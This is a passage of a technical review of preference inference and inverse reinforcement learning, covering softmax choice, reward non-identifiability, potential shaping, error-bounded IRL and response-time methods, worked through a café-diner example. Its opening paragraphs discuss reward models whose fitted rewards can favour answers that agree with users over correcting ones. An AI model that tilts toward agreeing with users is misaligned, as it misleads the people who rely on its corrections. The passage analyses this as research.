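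Shapira and colleagues focus on a different reversal. Averaged over pairs with one answer of each kind, the log odds are 0.32 in favour of the answers that agree with the user, but the fitted rewards are about 0.07 higher on average for the correcting answers. This is a mistake if we measure the preference by average log odds, but not if we measure it by the share of comparisons won, because correcting answers win 51.6 per cent of those comparisons. The average log odds favour agreement mainly because b beats d so often.

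They also prove when such a reversal can't happen. Suppose all the real and predicted probabilities in mixed pairs lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the predictions are wrong by ε on average. The fitted rewards then favour agreement whenever the average log odds do so by more than

ε / [δ(1 − δ)].

If the probabilities lie between 20 and 80 per cent and the average error is 2 percentage points, a tilt of 0.125 is enough. In the four-answer example, the average error is about 17 points and some probabilities are as extreme as 98 per cent, so the tilt would have to exceed 8.8.

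### Assuming only a limit on the loss

A more cautious observer can avoid specifying how the agent makes mistakes. Jeon and colleagues derived softmax from a limit on the average loss and the assumption of maximum entropy. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) use only the limit. Their method keeps every reward function under which the agent's average reward is within a stated amount of the best possible. When several agents share a reward function, the method keeps only the functions that satisfy every agent's limit.

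The careless diner loses an average of 0.73 per lunch. Suppose the observer knows only that this average is at most 0.8. If A is the best café, its advantages over B and C can then add up to at most 12. The real gaps of 1 and 10 are within this limit, and so are the two gaps of 2.6 from the softmax estimate. B or C could instead be the best, but neither can be better than A by more than 0.92. The observer can therefore book A every day and be sure that the diner loses at most 0.92 per lunch compared with the best café.

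Suppose a second diner with the same tastes splits their lunches evenly between A and B, with an average loss of at most 0.6. A can then be at most 1.2 better than B, which rules out the softmax estimate of 2.6. If A closes, the two records together also make B the safer suggestion, because C is at most 1.2 better than B, while B could be as much as 12 better than C. The softmax observer who saw only the first diner had no reason to prefer B or C to the other.

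Kim and colleagues prove that adding agents never widens the set of compatible reward functions, and identify when a new agent narrows it. For example, the set narrows if the new agent takes actions that no earlier agent took and its stated limit is small enough. Poiani and colleagues had earlier used imperfect agents to narrow the set, but they needed data from at least one optimal agent. Kim and colleagues show that, even without data from an optimal agent, the set can come close to the one such an agent would give. This happens if some mixture of the imperfect agents behaves almost optimally and their limits are small, or if their different mistakes rule out enough of the wrong reward functions.

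They also construct cases in which softmax over paths, even with a separate β for each agent, keeps a fixed error while their own error limit becomes as small as we like. A method based on ranking the agents can fail in the same way. A softmax model treats frequent behaviour as evidence of high reward, but several imperfect agents may all often do something that the best agent would not.

The approach depends on correct limits. If the observer assumed that the careless diner lost at most 0.5 per lunch, A's two advantages could add up to only 7.5, and the observer would rule out the diner's real values. Setting the limit too high is safer but leaves more reward functions in the set. An experimenter could estimate a person's losses on tasks with known rewards, as Ghosal and colleagues did for β, but the person might lose more on other tasks.

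The set also always includes complete indifference, which fits any behaviour. Kim and colleagues therefore need a way to choose among the compatible functions before they can train a new agent. They use an idea related to Lazzati and Metelli's averaging.

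## Whether the decision rule can be learned from behaviour

An observer who doubts the assumed decision rule might try to infer both the rule and the agent's values from its choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't determine both. They describe an agent as a reward function paired with a decision rule that turns the reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the policy. Any reward function is compatible with that policy, because it can be paired with a rule that produces the policy whatever the reward.

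### Three explanations that fit any diary

Take the diary A A B A A B A A B A. The following pairs all reproduce it exactly.

| Reward | Decision rule | What would help this diner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for each lunch in the diary, 0 for the alternative | Always take the highest reward | Booking the same lunches |
| −1 for each lunch in the diary, 0 for the alternative | Always take the lowest reward | Booking the other café each day |
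| 0 for everything | Follow the diary regardless | Nothing |

The same construction works for a complete policy, so the three explanations also predict the same future choices. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't help distinguish them, because each explanation can be extended in the same way to fit the new behaviour.

Softmax choice has a similar ambiguity. The chance of going to A is σ(βd), so a diner with a gap of 0.85 and β = 1 behaves exactly like one with a gap of −0.85 and β = −1. The second diner prefers B but usually picks A. The likelihoods are equal, so observing more lunches can't change the odds between the two. The estimates so far avoided this problem only by assuming β is positive.

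An assistant cannot rule out a large loss by planning cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that, for any policy the assistant follows, there is a reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss. Without assumptions about the decision rule, the observer can't exclude that reward function.

### Whether the simplest explanation is the right one

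When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a decision rule and reward function together by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair.

They first show that the three odd explanations are nearly as simple as the simplest compatible pair. A program that produces a compatible pair can produce the policy by applying the rule to the reward. A few more instructions then turn the policy into one of the odd pairs, for example "give a reward of 1 if the action matches the policy". If the shortest compatible pair takes K bits, each odd pair therefore takes at most K + c, where c is the length of the extra instructions. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the rule also takes only a few more instructions, so every sensible explanation has a version with both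 signs reversed that is about the same length.

The other half of the argument is a conjecture that sensible explanations are much longer than the minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann give three reasons:

- A sensible explanation has to specify every bias in detail. The last digits of people's social security numbers influence how much they will pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine.
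- People disagree about which behaviour is rational, both between cultures and within them, so an explanation includes judgements that the policy doesn't settle.
- Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple method for a very long time without finding one.

The proved half establishes less than it may seem to, because a standard simplicity prior only halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit. If c is 20 bits, a sensible explanation could still be a million times as probable as the odd ones. The conclusion therefore depends on the conjecture, and the first reason for the conjecture is weak. Human behaviour is complicated, and any program that reproduces it must include the effect of the social security numbers. If the shortest such program simulates somebody pursuing goals by flawed methods, the sensible explanation is also the simplest. Past failures are also weak evidence,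 since physicists have no complete theory either and few of them conclude that simplicity is a bad guide.

Disagreement about rationality is a better reason. Singling out one of a million equally sensible explanations takes only about 20 extra bits, but under this prior those bits again make a millionfold difference in probability. Such small differences also depend on which programming language the observer chooses. The mirror image is the clearest example, because "find the largest" and "find the smallest" are equally short in most languages, and any difference in their length would not be evidence about the diner.

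Armstrong and Mindermann also consider penalising slow programs and requiring the rule and the reward to be about equally complex. The penalty doesn't rule out the agent with no preferences, whose program takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Requiring similar complexity would exclude all three odd pairs, but an observer could still meet this requirement by using one of them in some states and another in the rest.

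The comparison with physics also has a limit. A physicist who only wants predictions can use any laws that predict well, and all the explanations of the diner's choices predict equally well. But an assistant needs the reward function separately from the decision rule, so that it can choose things the diner would not have chosen. The brain may not contain a separate part that corresponds to a reward function. If it doesn't, deciding which of a person's tendencies are aims and which are mistakes is partly a judgement about what to respect.

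### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing information normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about one another's aims and mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions. Softmax choice with a positive β is a strong normative assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope weaker ones will be enough.

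An agent's internal reasoning could provide evidence about its decision rule. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only four tens could beat it, and Bob is unlikely to have them, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win and think, based on the cards, that she probably will, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. An observer who could read her reasoning and knew what each part of it referred to could tell which explanation was right.

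An obvious reply is to watch Alice on other occasions, such as when she knows Bob's hand. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work in practice, but only because we already make many assumptions when we interpret people. Their result therefore leaves room for preference inference, as long as an observer gets some assumptions from somewhere other than behaviour, and the observer should know which ones.

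### Two diners whom softmax cannot tell apart

Even an observer who knows that the agent chooses by softmax with β = 1 can't fully determine the reward in a sequential problem. Assign any number Φ(s) to each state and change the reward to

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)],

where γ is the discount factor and E averages over the states that might follow. This change, called potential shaping, leaves behaviour as it was. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives a short proof. The value of the next state rises by Φ(s′), which cancels the last term, so every Q-value in state s rises by the same Φ(s). Softmax depends only on differences between Q-values, so the probabilities stay the same. Magnac and Thesmar showed in 2002 that no other change to the reward has this property.

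In the loyalty card example, let Φ be −1 when the diner holds a stamp and 0 otherwise. Shaping changes the price-conscious diner's rewards into those of a proud diner, who enjoys paying at B and is slightly embarrassed to carry a stamp.

| Lunch | Price-conscious diner | Proud diner |
|---|---|---|
| A, without a stamp | 1 | 1 |
| B, paid | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| A, with a stamp | 1 | 0.9 |
| B, free | 2 | 1 |

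The proud diner gains 0.9 more than the price-conscious diner on the day of the paid lunch and 1 less on the day of the free one. These differences cancel out at a discount factor of 0.9, so both diners go to B 55 per cent of the time without a stamp and 57 per cent with one. But if café B ends the scheme, the price-conscious diner will go to A 62 per cent of the time and the proud diner 40 per cent.

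While the scheme continues, an assistant doesn't need to know which diner it is helping. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that all rewards in such a family give the same difference in value between any two plans, provided the environment and the discount factor stay the same. The observer can also predict what the agent will do after losing an option. Predicting behaviour under changed dynamics generally requires more assumptions.

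Economists often want to predict what would happen under different conditions. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long had very high taxes on new cars and so offers little evidence of what lower taxes would do. The researchers estimated car buyers' preferences under the existing taxes and predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and reduce emissions.

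### Fixing part of the reward in advance

The usual remedy in econometrics is to treat the reward of one action in each state as known. In Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, that action is replacing the engine.

In the café example, the observer can set lunch at A to 0, with or without a stamp. Going to A doesn't change the state, so its Q-value is 0.9V(s), where V(s) is the smoothed maximum of the Q-values. The softmax rule gives ln P(A | s) = 0.9V(s) − V(s), and therefore

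V(s) = −10 ln P(A | s).

This version allows for noise in the diner's later choices, which changes the shares slightly. The price-conscious diner goes to A 45.4 per cent of the time without a stamp and 42.1 per cent with one. The state without a stamp is worth 7.89 and the state with one is worth 8.64. Without a stamp, the log odds of B over A are 0.18. Subtracting the discounted benefit of gaining a stamp, 0.68, gives a reward of −0.5 for a paid lunch at B. The same method gives a reward of 1 for a free lunch. Both rewards are correct relative to the reward for A.

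The method is sensitive to small errors. If the observer measured the share of A without a stamp as 44.5 per cent instead of 45.4, the estimated reward for a paid lunch would be about −0.27.

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation because it doesn't restrict which behaviour the model can fit, but it does affect predictions about new environments. The proud diner enjoys A slightly less when holding a stamp, so the anchor is false for that diner. An observer who used it would attribute the price-conscious diner's rewards to the proud diner and wrongly predict a move to A when the scheme ended. Van der Laan and colleagues generalise the anchor to any known average of the rewards in each state, which would also have to be correct for such predictions to be reliable.

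Machine learning has tried to learn the split between reward and potential. Adversarial IRL, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains a classifier to distinguish the agent's steps from an imitator's. The classifier's score is the sum of a reward term and a shaping term, in the hope that training will separate them. Kang shows that this works only under four conditions:

- The reward depends on the state and not on the action.
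- Every action has a certain outcome.
- The states are sufficiently connected, and the data cover them.
- Training reaches its exact end point.

In the café model, the first condition would mean that the diner cared only about holding a stamp, not about which lunch they ate.

### Learning biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the decision rule itself. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. We can't tell from a softmax model of choice whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

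A neural network represents the decision rule, taking a map of the environment and a reward function and producing a policy. Its structure imitates the repeated calculation in the Bellman equation, but training can adjust the details. Once the network has learned how the agent plans, the observer can hold it fixed and search for the reward function that makes it reproduce the agent's behaviour.

Training the network and the rewards together would run into Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, since a rule that minimises the negative of the reward fits the behaviour just as well as one that maximises the reward. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that the agent plans in the same way in similar environments, and add one of two other assumptions. In one method, the observer knows the reward for some tasks and learns the rule from those, which extends the idea of calibrating β on known rewards.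 In the other, the observer assumes that the agent is close to optimal and keeps the learned rule close to optimal planning.

Shah and colleagues tested both methods on simulated agents in small grids. Some agents discounted hyperbolically, some looked only a few steps ahead, and others over- or underestimated the chance of slipping. Learning the rule could give better rewards than assuming the wrong one. But the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and this reduced rewards far more than learning the bias increased them. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the agent did better, even when the observer had some known rewards to learn from. They conclude that observers need a compromise between learning from data and using known human biases.

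The loss of accuracy came from the networks available in 2019, and better ones could reduce it, but the assumptions would still be necessary. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

This approach is best suited to separating two of the five explanations for the diner's variation, systematic bias and random error. Known rewards also rule out the mirror image, because a diner who accepts the task of earning points and usually picks the café that earns them is not trying to lose. But known rewards can't show whether the diner has hidden reasons for choosing B for an ordinary lunch. If those reasons follow a pattern, the network may learn to treat them as a bias. The method also assumes that the agent's policy is fixed within each environment, so it doesn't model exploration or a taste for variety unless the state includes past choices.

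### Watching the agent in several environments

The price-conscious and proud diners behave differently once café B ends its scheme, so an observer who saw them before and after could tell them apart. More data from a single environment cannot replace observing both. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the squared error in the reward weights shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, but their measure of error excludes differences that behaviour in that environment cannot reveal.

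Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study which environments to use when demonstrations are hard to collect. For each environment, they calculate how much a small change in the reward weights would change the agent's best policy. If the policy wouldn't change at all, as with the shift between the two diners while the scheme runs, demonstrations can't help. Their method first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate, then repeatedly picks the one that would reveal most about what earlier demonstrations left uncertain.

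They prove that, after the first phase, the largest loss across the available environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. Having more environments to choose from lengthens the first phase but doesn't slow the later improvement. Some error can remain permanently in an environment outside the set if its best plan depends on something that no available environment reveals.

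In one test, the observer had ten randomly generated environments and 100 demonstrations. The table shows 100 times the largest loss in 1,000 new environments.

| How the observer chose environments | Ten equally different environments | Ten unevenly different environments |
|---|---|---|
| Most informative, from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Cycling first, then most informative | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Cycling throughout | 3.2 | 19.6 |
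| One environment only | 18.2 | 24.4 |

Using several environments mattered most when they were equally different, and choosing among them mattered more when some were nearly redundant. In another test with 100 mazes, choosing the most informative maze from the start achieved with 20 demonstrations what cycling through the mazes achieved with 100. This method often picked mazes where the agent couldn't reach any goal. The agent then wandered at random, which showed that it valued all the ordinary squares equally. The version without the first phase did best, although the guarantee requires that phase.

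All the agents were simulated and chose by softmax. The observer knew β and the relevant features, and the reward weights stayed the same throughout. If the agent doesn't follow the assumed rule, the guarantee includes an extra error that grows as the agent's behaviour gets further from optimal.

Observing behaviour in several environments can also expose a wrong decision rule, if the observer restricts the reward enough. Suppose the diner is short-sighted and considers only today's lunch. They pay at B 38 per cent of the time, whether or not the scheme is running, and take a free lunch there 73 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes a far-sighted softmax model and fixes the reward for A at 0 would infer that a paid lunch at B is worth about 8 less than A while the scheme runs, but only 0.5 less afterwards. No single set of rewards fits both periods, so the observer learns that the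 model is wrong. If the reward for A were not fixed, a far-sighted diner who likes A less when holding a stamp would fit both.

This kind of evidence can therefore separate some systematic biases from random error. It can't separate hidden reasons from a liking for variety when both take their standard softmax forms. Kang proves that the two then lead to identical behaviour in sequential problems too, if their scales match. The observer must also assume that the agent already understands each environment, since a diner faced with a new loyalty scheme may start exploring again. And the diner who prefers B but has a negative β still can't be distinguished from one who prefers A.

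### Using response times

In the drift-diffusion model, with a value gap of v and the tally's barriers at +b and −b, the chance of choosing A is σ(2bv), so b scales the value gap as β does in the softmax model. Response times can separate b from v for one person, as the earlier example of two diners showed. Echenique and colleagues extend this to anonymous people who each answer once.

In the earlier example, 60 per cent of diners prefer A by 2 and 40 per cent prefer B by 5. A softmax model fitted to their choices favours A, although on average they prefer B by 0.8. With b = 0.5, which corresponds to β = 1, the diners who prefer B decide about twice as fast, taking 0.10 units of time on average rather than 0.19. Dividing the average finishing point of the tally by the average time works for one person, but here it gives 0.20 in favour of A, which is still the wrong order.

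Echenique and colleagues instead weight each answer by a function of its response time and b. They prove that with exactly one smooth function, a person's weighted answer equals, on average, their value gap. The average weight is 2.63 for the diners who prefer A and 5.07 for those who prefer B. After allowing for mistakes, the weighted answers average 2 and −5 in the two groups, and the overall average is the correct −0.8.

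The observer can also estimate b from the data, because the frequency of extremely fast answers depends mainly on how far apart the barriers are. The drift has had little time to affect those answers. Once the observer knows both b and the average gap, they can identify the option with the highest average value given enough data, which choices alone can't guarantee.

The test used 13,793 choices in which 98 people picked either a smaller reward today or a larger one up to a year later. The target was the average of the weights fitted to each person separately. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the direction of the new method's estimate was less than 4 degrees from the target, while ordinary softmax was 6 to 7 degrees away. The improvement was small because softmax already did well on these data. The target came from softmax models, so the test doesn't show whether either method recovers what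 people value.

The method assumes that everyone has the same barriers. If barriers differed, a cautious person with a strong preference could look like a hasty person with a weak one. Real response times also include reading and moving the mouse, which particularly affects the very fast answers used to estimate b. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems. They also note that the standard datasets for training language models don't yet record response times.

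Response times can help distinguish errors from choices made for hidden reasons. If the value gap is fixed, the model predicts that mistaken choices take as long on average as correct ones. If rain changes the gap from day to day, the average times for choosing lunch at A and at B will usually differ. But they would also differ if the tally started closer to one barrier, perhaps because of habit.

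Response times are less useful for the other explanations. When Agranov and Ortoleva's students deliberately varied their answers, they took about two seconds over each repetition, which would imply a strong preference under this model. A diner who gives in to the pastries may also decide quickly. Exploration can slow the drift and look like a weaker preference. Response times also don't show which way the tally should drift. If it drifted towards the worse café, the diner would make the same choices in the same time as somebody with the opposite values.
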